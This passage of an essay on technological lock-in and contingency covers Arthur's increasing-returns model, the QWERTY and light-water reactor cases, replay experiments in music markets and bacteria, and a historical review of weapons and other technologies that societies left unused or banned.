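The economist W. Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to markets in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He considers two new technologies, A and B, that do the same job. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each has to buy one of the two and keep it. Half of them, the R customers, naturally prefer A, and the rest, the S customers, prefer B.

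An R customer gets a payoff of a_R + r·n_A from buying A and b_R + r·n_B from buying B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already bought each. An S customer gets a_S + s·n_A from A and b_S + s·n_B from B. A technology becomes more attractive as it spreads if r and s are positive, and less attractive if they are negative.

If r and s are zero, returns are constant and all customers buy the technology they prefer. A's share of the market then approaches 50 per cent, with a typical deviation of 50/√n percentage points after n customers, or 5 points after 100 customers and half a point after 10,000. One technology may be ahead by many customers, but its lead becomes tiny compared with the market.

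If r and s are negative, a technology gets worse as more people adopt it. For example, hydroelectric power gets more expensive after people dam the best rivers. Customers then switch to whichever technology is behind, which keeps the market shares close to equal.

With positive r and s, accidents can decide the outcome. An S customer will give up their natural preference and buy A once

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s,

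and an R customer will buy B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. After the lead passes either threshold, every new customer buys the leading technology, so the lead can only grow.

Before that happens, the lead goes up or down by one with each customer, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses until he reaches a target or is ruined. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, analyses the contest this way. If A wins on reaching a lead of U and B wins on reaching a lead of L, A starts with a chance of L/(L + U) of winning. With both thresholds at ten customers, each technology has an even chance, and the contest takes 100 customers on average. If A happens to get five ahead, its chance rises to 75 per cent.

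Luck matters less when customers lean towards one option. If 55 per cent of them prefer A and the thresholds are still ten, B wins about 12 per cent of the time. If the feedback is half as strong, which doubles the thresholds to twenty, B wins less than 2 per cent of the time. Historians would therefore have to know how strong the feedback was compared with people's preferences to judge how much chance mattered in a real case, and they rarely have good figures for either.

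Arthur uses "small events" to mean whatever lies outside the knowledge of an observer who knows the costs and everyone's preferences but not the order in which customers arrive. An earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers can choose either side of the road. A dog running into the road might determine which side everyone uses, and nobody could have predicted that from the drivers' preferences.

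The winning technology can also be the worse one. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and A gives a payoff of 10 plus 1 for each previous buyer of A, while B gives 8 plus 3 for each previous buyer of B. The first customer buys A, and so does everybody after. The eleventh buyer gets 20 from A, but would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen it. By then, a subsidy for B of less than 12 wouldn't change anyone's choice, but a larger one would move this buyer and all later ones to B.

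Chance plays no part in this example, because A wins every time. Feedback and contingency are therefore different, although people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that people have come to apply the term "path dependence" to almost any process in which they can claim to find increasing returns.

The model assumes that the benefits of popularity never level off and that nobody owns either technology. Both assumptions make lock-in more likely than it would be in many real markets. Arthur accepts that if the benefits level off, both technologies may survive. If a company owned the better design, it could sell it at a loss until it had enough customers.

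### Whether the wrong keyboard won

Most keyboards for English have the letters QWERTY in the top row. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, presented this as an accident that became permanent. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and completed the layout. It moved the R into the top row so that a salesman could impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER from that row.

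The QWERTY layout had no great lead at first. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Other companies soon sold typewriters that couldn't jam in the same way, some with a keyboard that put ten very common letters in one row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly settling on QWERTY.

David attributes this to the spread of touch typing, which teachers developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the layout that most typists knew. As more people used a layout, the cost of using it fell. Retraining a typist was also expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David compares this to an urn in which the feedback is strong enough for one colour to take over.

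David's claim that the industry chose "the wrong system" requires that a better one existed. The main candidate is the keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that typists retrained on Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They had serious criticisms of the Navy's work. The two groups of typists weren't comparable. The experimenters also measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first day to the last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four days to the average of the last four, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller.

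A later test for the General Services Administration, which manages supplies for the US government, was less favourable to Dvorak. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Earle Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on the new layout, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave them further practice while a matched group practised on QWERTY, and the Dvorak group showed no advantage.

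Some arithmetic suggests that QWERTY can't be much worse than other layouts. Someone who types for 500 hours a year and becomes 20 per cent faster saves about 83 hours a year, and would recover 100 hours of retraining in a little over a year. With a gain of 2 per cent, it would take about ten years. Employers may not want to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere, as David points out, but people who type for themselves don't face that problem. Since the 1980s, personal computers have also let them change layouts at almost no cost. Most of them have stayed with QWERTY, which would be quite hard to explain if the gain were large.

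Laboratory evidence also counts against David's interpretation. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of a market staying with an inferior product. They concluded that such lock-in is mainly a theoretical worry and not much of a danger in real markets. But people in a laboratory can usually change their minds in the next round, and they haven't spent years learning a skill that only works with one product. The experiment is therefore better evidence about markets where switching is easy than about markets where it is hard.

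The typing tests and the experiment don't rule out luck. If several layouts were about equally good, chance may well have determined which one prevailed, with very little harm to anyone. Kay (2013) disputes even this in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY and its relatives, such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, were efficient adaptations to their users' needs and technical problems. David himself said that his story was only an illustration and didn't establish how much of the world works this way.

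### How a naval reactor became the standard

The choice of reactor design matters more than the choice of keyboard layout. Most nuclear power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. Others use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or use graphite to slow the neutrons and a gas to cool the fuel. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light water came to dominate largely because it was developed early and intensively, although experts considered other designs better.

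The US Navy did much of that early work because it wanted engines for submarines. Admiral Hyman Rickover's team then adapted a naval design for the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* recounts that the plant was running less than four years after construction began, when the government felt pressure to compete with the Soviet Union. By the time other designs were ready for sale, light-water reactors had a long lead in experience.

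A lead like this can hide a rival's advantages. If the cost of a plant falls by 10 per cent with each doubling of the number built, the sixteenth plant of a design costs about a third less than the first. A rival design that would be 20 per cent cheaper with equal experience would then cost 22 per cent more for its first plant, and an electricity company has little reason to pay the difference for the benefit of later buyers.

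Reactor costs may not have fallen with experience. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (Grubler, 2010) found that French reactors became more expensive to build as the country built more of them. If experience didn't reduce costs, the advantage of light-water reactors must have come from something else, such as established suppliers, trained staff or regulators who knew the design. It is also hard to show that an alternative would have been better, since nobody built the rivals in comparable numbers.

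The Navy chose light water because a submarine needs a compact reactor and there was good reason to think that water would work. It was an accident, however, that the needs of submarines shaped an industry that supplies power stations on land. This fits Arthur's definition of a small event as something outside the economics of the market in question, even though its scale was large.

Canada kept its own heavy-water design, and Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, so a government willing to pay could resist the dominant design. All these countries got the same basic capability, electricity from nuclear fission, so the case doesn't contradict the completion conjecture. But the designs have different political effects. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and a country that can enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it further for a bomb. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural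 uranium, but can also make it easier to produce plutonium. Chance in the choice of design can therefore affect what inspectors have to watch and which countries come close to having a weapon.

### The same music market, run eight times

Historians see each case once, so they can't tell how often it would have turned out differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem by creating several copies of a market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download.

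The experimenters assigned participants at random to an independent group or to one of eight separate "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while people in the worlds could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Since all eight worlds began with no downloads and participants were assigned at random, large differences between the worlds could only come from accidents and how people responded to them.

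In the first experiment, which included about half of the participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices more noticeable. Seeing those choices made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, and both effects were stronger in the second experiment.

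Salganik and colleagues used popularity in the independent group as a measure of quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. In a 2007 article for the *New York Times*, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the best five had about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five, compared with about 10 per cent if quality had made no difference.

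In a paper published in 2009, Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 participants from a different population and got similar results, even though the participants had different tastes and habits. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) had also tested whether false information about popularity could become self-fulfilling. They reversed the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and observed what 12,207 participants did. Most songs kept some of their false popularity or unpopularity, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

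Feedback may also be weaker outside such experiments. In *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and colleagues (2014) gave early successes to randomly chosen people on real websites, for example by donating to their projects or signing their petitions. These people later did better than similar people who received nothing. But larger gifts produced little further benefit, whereas we would expect them to help more if every lead kept growing.

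The music market is good evidence that identical groups can end up with different favourites, but much weaker evidence about technologies that affect a society's wealth or military strength. A world that preferred a mediocre song lost almost nothing, and the worlds could not conquer or trade with one another. The participants also made quick, free choices among unfamiliar songs. Fashions, technical standards and public attitudes to new inventions resemble this situation more closely than weapons do.

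Public attitudes can affect how governments regulate a technology. *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (Macy, Deri, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) used the same design to study political opinions, with 4,581 participants in two experiments. When Democrats and Republicans could see which party's supporters had already agreed with a statement, the parties became much more divided. But the party that supported a position in one world was as likely to oppose it as to support it in another. The statements were new enough that few people had firm views, and a real party also has donors and old commitments. Still, the result suggests that a few early supporters could decide which party comes to favour restricting a new technology, and therefore what happens to the technology after an election.

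### Replaying the evolution of bacteria

The music experiments tested choices between existing products, while an experiment on bacteria comes closer to testing how a new capability is invented. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical conditions, with a small daily supply of glucose. Their flasks also contained citrate, which this species normally can't use as food when oxygen is present.

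For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat the citrate. By generation 31,500, bacteria in one population could eat it, and that population grew much larger. The other eleven still could not after 60,000 generations.

The change may have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it may have needed earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. The laboratory had regularly frozen samples of the bacteria, so Blount, Borland and Lenski could test these explanations in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008). They revived samples from different times and let them evolve again.

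Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken during the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely. They concluded that a mutation which made the later change possible had appeared in this population by generation 20,000. The innovation therefore depended on the population's earlier history, and someone who restarted the experiment from 1988 would probably have waited a very long time to see it again.

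*Genomic Analysis of a Key Innovation* (Blount, Barrick, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) later identified the main genetic step. The bacteria had copied a piece of their DNA in a way that put a gene for transporting citrate next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The species already had the gene but couldn't use it with oxygen present. Further mutations then made the bacteria more efficient at using citrate.

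The ability to use citrate was much less rare when experimenters selected for it directly. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization*, obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations and the rest within about 100. They argued that the long delay in Lenski's experiment was a product of its conditions. Changing the conditions can therefore remove most of the delay, though the replay results still show that history made a difference under Lenski's conditions.

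Both findings are relevant to the completion conjecture. An innovation may need a prerequisite that has no obvious connection with it, and whether the prerequisite appears first can be a matter of luck. But a capability that is almost unattainable by accident may be fairly easy to find by looking for it. Unlike the bacteria in Lenski's flasks, people can recognise that citrate would be useful and search for a way to use it. They can also copy a neighbour who has succeeded, whereas the twelve flasks never exchanged bacteria. The experiment is therefore a better model of isolated societies with little deliberate research than of the modern world, and it probably exaggerates how long an accident can delay a capability today.

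### When an assassin misses

Luck in who governs is harder to study because nobody can assign leaders to countries at random. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) uses assassination attempts instead. Once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, small accidents often decide whether the leader dies. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

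Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They focused on the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, and compared what happened after successes and after failures. A comparison with countries where nobody tried to kill the leader would have been misleading, because attempts are more common in troubled times.

A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after one survived an assassination attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to happen through regular procedures, rather than through a coup or other irregular seizure of power. Some of these effects were still visible ten years later. Jones and Olken found no such effect on institutions when the target was a democratic leader. The results for war were weaker. A successful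 assassination seemed to make small conflicts worse, but may have helped to end large ones sooner.

An effect of 13 percentage points means about one additional transition for every eight autocrats killed, so most of these deaths didn't change the form of government. Part of the difference may also come from the failed attacks, because an autocrat who survives one may become more repressive. And with only 59 deaths, the estimates can't be very precise.

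*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), an earlier study by the same economists, avoided some of these problems by examining 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, and the effect was strongest in autocracies. Growth could rise or fall, depending on who had died and who succeeded them.

Together these studies make it likely that luck matters more where one person holds great power. If an autocrat controls how a country uses a new capability, a bullet that misses by a few centimetres could affect that use for years. Courts, parties and elections limit how much depends on one person, so the same accident has less effect. But the studies measured democracy, war and growth over a decade or so, not how governments used particular technologies. They don't show whether the countries would have reached the same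 outcomes after a century anyway, and they provide little evidence about accidents that affect every country at once, such as a false alarm that starts a nuclear war.

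## The record of capabilities left unused or banned

People have quite a few important capabilities that they leave unused, so obtaining a capability isn't enough to determine its use. The best-known example is the nuclear bomb, which no country has used in war since 1945.

People can decline to research a technology, build a working version, stockpile it or use it. When a state has weapons but leaves them unused, that is evidence against fixed use, the claim that capabilities, once developed, determine how people live. It is not evidence against the technological completion conjecture, because the state already has the capability. Only refusals to research or build a technology are relevant to that conjecture.

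| Capability | Where people held back | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Use in war since 1945, and possession by most states | Nine states keep them |
| Chemical weapons | Possession and use | Some governments and a few individuals have used them |
| Biological weapons | Development and possession | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Blinding lasers | Use | Developers made lasers that dazzle people instead |
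| Human reproductive cloning | Development | Scientists clone animals |
| Wheeled transport in Mesoamerica | Use | People put wheels on toys |
| Cooling the planet with aerosols | Research | Scientists published far more on it after 2006 |

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

In his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas estimates that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different state, roughly three in four ended without a lasting arsenal. This probably overstates the restraint, because some governments that considered a bomb may never have been close to building one.

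Some states did give up a real option to acquire nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire them like any other new weapon. Sweden and Switzerland dropped the idea without an American promise to defend them. Barnett and colleagues cite the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that people can't refuse a technology that has no substitute. But Sweden and Switzerland have stayed rich and independent for decades without them, though the nuclear-armed alliance around them may have given them some protection without promising it.

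According to Sandberg, governments failed to keep the basic science of the nuclear bomb secret, but they could restrict the raw materials, processes and key components because the engineering is difficult. He adds that these restrictions have depended more on political pressure than on law.

Tannenwald argues that deterrence, the usual explanation for why nobody has used the bomb since Nagasaki, is incomplete at best, because nuclear states have also held back against enemies who couldn't retaliate in kind. The United States didn't use the bomb again in the ten or so years after the war, when it had a monopoly or an overwhelming lead. In Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs equal in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, but no nuclear ones. Britain didn't use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. States without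 the bomb may have counted on this restraint. China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked the forces of nuclear powers, and Iraq did so in 1991 although the United States and Israel had about 20,000 warheads between them.

Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons partly to a taboo, by which she means the belief that using them first is wrong, not just the fact that nobody does it. This belief also led people to see nuclear bombs as weapons of mass destruction, which no civilised state would use, and other bombs as ordinary. She thinks the taboo has made nuclear use less likely.

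A sceptic could reply that powerful states support a norm when it suits them. Tannenwald acknowledges in a later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, that a taboo fits easily with theories of rational self-interest, because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them. Her best counter-argument is that the taboo wasn't simply an instrument of American policy, since grassroots peace movements did much to create it and the American government resisted it for many years.

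Early leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) recounts that President Eisenhower's administration considered atomic weapons as a way to end the Korean War, and that in the Berlin crisis of 1961 advisers gave President Kennedy a plan whose last phase was general nuclear war. Tannenwald accepts that the norm against nuclear use was not yet a full taboo in its early days, so other things must have helped to prevent it. She discusses rival explanations, including a shortage of bombs and worry about long-term consequences, and grants that luck played a part. A nuclear bomb is also a poor weapon against guerrillas in a jungle. Historians have only one Cold War to study, so they can't easily separate these causes.

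Tannenwald also defines "non-use" narrowly, counting a nuclear weapon as used only when a state drops or launches it outside a test. Nuclear states have relied on their weapons throughout the period of non-use to make threats and reassure allies. She also suggests that the taboo may shield other weapons from criticism, and the bombing of Vietnam is an example of how much destruction the taboo allows.

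### Gas, germs and lasers

Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War. In the Second, the main powers in Europe kept large stocks of it but didn't use it on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was probably part of the reason. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone can't explain why states have refrained from using either chemical or nuclear weapons, and that people's moral rejection of them also mattered.

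Since 1997 a treaty has also banned the possession of chemical weapons, and Sandberg considers the organisation that enforces it fairly effective. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Syria used it against its own people in the 2010s. Still, chemical weapons are far less widespread than they could be.

The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans their development and possession but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992. Until then, anyone who judged the ban by its membership would have wrongly counted the Soviet Union as complying.

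The Soviet Union, one of the most powerful countries in the world, completely disregarded the ban on developing and possessing biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, it never used the weapons from this programme in a war. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo has reduced the spread of biological weapons so far, but that the danger may be growing.

The nuclear powers could give up chemical and biological weapons with less risk to their security than other countries, because they kept a more powerful weapon. This fits Barnett and colleagues' point about substitutes.

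Blinding lasers are a rarer case, because states banned them in advance. A United Nations protocol of October 1995, which came into force in 1998, forbids its members to use laser weapons meant to blind people. In a statement that Sandberg quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross said this was the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that a weapon had been banned before its first use in battle. Most states have supported the protocol. But interest in such weapons seems low, and an army that can shoot an enemy soldier gains fairly little from being able to blind him. Developers have also since produced lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get round the ban.

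### Cloning and edited embryos

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of somebody else. Nobody has given credible evidence of having done it. Sandberg thinks the restriction has worked simply because very few people want a clone. If he is right, we can learn little from this case about whether a ban could survive strong demand.

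Parents might want to edit the genes of their embryos, since it could prevent disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The reaction to He's experiment suggests that the norm against it was strong, but it didn't stop him. Many laboratories had the skills and equipment, and only one scientist had to decide to go ahead, as in the unilateralist's curse. Punishing him may still have deterred others. Even if a ban can't prevent the first attempt, a technique that nobody can openly publish, sell or practise will probably spread slowly.

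### Wheels without carts

Mesoamericans made little use of the wheel, even without a ban. They put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels when the Spanish arrived. They did have good roads. Drago quotes a description of the Maya's raised limestone causeways, which were often ten to twelve feet wide. One, at Coba in the Yucatán, ran almost straight for more than sixty miles.

Some historians argue that carts were lacking because there were no large domesticated animals to pull them. Drago disagrees, because people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows. He adds that the Incas of South America had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of harnessing them to carts.

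The point about wheelbarrows is weaker than it looks. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages, so people who see wheels every day can still overlook the wheelbarrow. A full-sized cart also needs much stronger axles and bearings than a toy, and is little use on steep or muddy paths where a porter can still walk.

The Mesoamerican case is good evidence that people can know a principle for centuries without putting it to its most familiar use. It is weaker evidence that they turned down a large advantage, because we don't know how much labour a handcart would have saved them. Whether they left a capability unused also depends on how one defines it. Mesoamericans could make something roll on an axle and hardly used that ability, but they may never have been able to move heavy goods on wheels.

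### Bans that people got round

By Sandberg's dates, Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied against it. The ban lasted 63 years, longer than the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons or blinding lasers have been in force. In 1940 an observer could reasonably have listed margarine as a technology that a modern country had given up.

The American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s failed much sooner. An encryption program is just information, which people could copy anywhere at almost no cost, so export controls became hard to enforce as the internet grew. File sharing has survived worldwide prosecution for similar reasons. Sandberg suggests that innovation in file sharing has slowed mainly because streaming became cheap and convenient, rather than because of prosecution.

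Drug crime has perhaps received more legal attention than any other kind of crime, yet people still make and use recreational drugs almost everywhere. Prohibition did hold back research that society might have wanted. Scientists mostly stopped studying how people could use these drugs, and work on psychedelics has begun to recover only as attitudes have changed. Criminals, meanwhile, found new ways to make fentanyl and invented compounds that the law didn't yet cover.

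Sandberg thinks research and commerce are generally more sensitive to bans than technologies are. Scientists usually work in the open and depend on grants and reputation, and businesses avoid legal risk, whereas a drug dealer is already breaking the law. But researchers can sometimes find other funders. In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private donors and some states then paid for work on embryonic stem cells, and the field continued.

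### When a ban is likely to hold

Sandberg concludes from these cases that a ban can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or its use is obvious;
- few people want it, or nobody does;
- a single body makes and enforces the decision.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers.

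A single point of control helps explain how the United States limited online gambling. In 2006 it barred banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling websites, without outlawing online gambling itself. Some gamblers got around the law, but no large American market developed. The government would have had great difficulty policing every gambler, but it could easily supervise the banks.

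A technology can meet only some of the conditions. Several governments have badly wanted nuclear weapons, and no world authority can forbid them, but the facilities are so large and difficult to build that control has partly worked. Encryption met none of the conditions. Sandberg doesn't say how to weight the conditions, and he drew them from the cases they explain, so we would expect them to fit. A better test would be to apply them to bans he hadn't considered.

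Those who campaign to ban a new technology are often companies whose business it threatens, so a technology that threatens no company's business may develop until it is hard to stop. People who would object to it for other reasons seldom know about it early on, when they could influence it most. Policy scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

None of the bans Sandberg examined prevented every violation. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile if each violation does limited harm, as with poor-quality goods or gambling, but it is nearly useless against a weapon that would let one person kill millions. He therefore expects somebody to develop cheap and deadly technologies eventually, even if they are illegal.

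### Two collections of cases

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has tried to study restraint more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choose a promising one and answer a set list of questions about it, including how much value people gave up and why.

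AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the project has investigated: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists plausible cases that the project has not examined, such as airships, nuclear explosives for construction, and various weapons.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century. A large country would gain at least tens of billions a year by itself, so it could profit even if it paid the whole cost. Governments haven't done it because they don't know enough about the risks, and most climate scientists and some environmental groups have opposed research into those risks.

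AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that this is circular, since people oppose the experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe. The restraint also seems to have depended on fairly few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing the subject, papers on it increased more than twentyfold within two years.

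Companies could have tested covid vaccines faster by infecting volunteers on purpose, which might have brought deployment forward by more than a month. The first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts attributes this caution partly to the incentives of regulators and ethics boards, who take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

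The project's main finding is that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists have particular influence early on. Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development, because people lose the chance to make it cheaper and safer through practice. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop existing technologies from spreading.

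AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is that the people who held back might not have received most of the benefit. A faster vaccine would have been worth an enormous amount to the world, but perhaps not much more than a slower one to the company that sold it. The incentive to proceed in these cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

In an online comment, Maas reported a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed much analysis. He scored each one subjectively on how strong the restraint was and how well the lesson would carry over to artificial general intelligence. In his 2022 essay he sorted examples by cause. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as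 powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never went beyond the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material.

Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than we would predict from rational self-interest, and often more common than people expected at the time. But some of his causes are doubtful. He attributes the decline of American electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers' taste for petrol cars, which they thought more masculine and better for touring. The batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range, which might be enough to explain the decline. The list also includes ideas that people overlooked, such as the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving but appeared only in 1733, after some five thousand years of looms. Such cases are evidence that the timing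 of inventions is contingent, but they aren't examples of restraint.

Both collections are drawn from cases where people held back, just as Barnett and colleagues' list is drawn from controls that failed, so neither collection can show how common restraint is. A count of 160 refusals would mean that people held back 80 per cent of the time if there had been 200 comparable temptations in history, but only 1 per cent of the time if there had been 16,000.

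### What the record leaves out

Low demand for a technology can be mistaken for restraint. Maas says that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Sandberg calls the technology limited and unreliable, and notes that militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist. If he is right, the members of the 1977 treaty against it gave up almost nothing. Maas also warns that historians can make the opposite mistake and assume that a state dropped a project because it would never have worked, when the real reason was moral concern or a treaty. Internal documents can sometimes settle the matter, because they record what officials thought they were giving up.

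Secrecy makes restraint look more common than it is. If about half of all secret weapons programmes eventually come to light, we should expect roughly one hidden programme for every known one. Secrecy distorts the record of weapons use less than the record of weapons development, because a nuclear explosion over a city is impossible to hide.

Successful suppression has the opposite effect, because it leaves little for historians to find. Since 1952 an American law has let the government impose secrecy on patents it considers dangerous to national security. According to Sandberg, such orders seem to keep inventions from the public, and they reduce later work on them even after the government lifts the order. Some technologies also disappear for physical reasons. *No True Scotland*, a later essay by Maas, describes wooden towers at least 400 feet high that the Kushan people built near modern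 Peshawar in the second century. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and they burned down. Nobody knows whether the hidden programmes outnumber the forgotten refusals, so it is hard to say which way the record misleads us overall.

None of these cases lasted long by the standards of the completion conjecture. If there were a constant 1 per cent chance each year that some state would use a nuclear weapon in war, the chance of no such use in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 44 per cent, so the record is compatible with that level of danger. Over several more centuries, though, some state would almost certainly use one. The yearly chance may fall if the taboo grows stronger, or rise if a state breaks it and gains from doing so.

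### Whether anyone has refused a decisive advantage

Most of this record is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' rule that people can't stop a technology that gives a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. Cloning brings its benefits slowly, blinding lasers have substitutes, and weather weapons didn't work well. Even geoengineering would bring a large country only modest gains, since a benefit of $50 billion a year is less than 0.2 per cent of the American economy.

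Drago complains that determinists can explain away any refusal afterwards, and *No True Scotland* makes a similar complaint about which societies count as evidence. Maas considers several definitions of a technological civilisation, including one that requires monuments and another that requires a contribution to the Industrial Revolution, and argues that none gives a good reason to exclude the societies that don't meet it. It is circular to define civilisations as societies that developed certain technologies and then say that all civilisations developed them. Maas would admit evidence from premodern societies and then weigh each case, though he agrees that we usually learn more about the present from recent cases.

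Researchers could test the determinist rule with predictions written before the outcome was known. Military planners have often estimated what a weapon would do for their country and how soon. A researcher could collect those estimates, remove any mention of what happened next, and ask independent judges which weapons were expected to give a decisive advantage and had no substitute. If states had often turned down the weapons the judges picked, that would be evidence against the rule.

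The test would have to separate the claim that somebody will develop any such technology from the claim that every competitor then has to adopt it and use it to the full. Nuclear weapons support the first claim, because the United States built them within a few years of learning that they were possible. They are poor evidence for the second, since most states have no bomb and those that do haven't used one in war for 81 years. The completion conjecture depends only on the first claim, while fixed use depends on something like the second.

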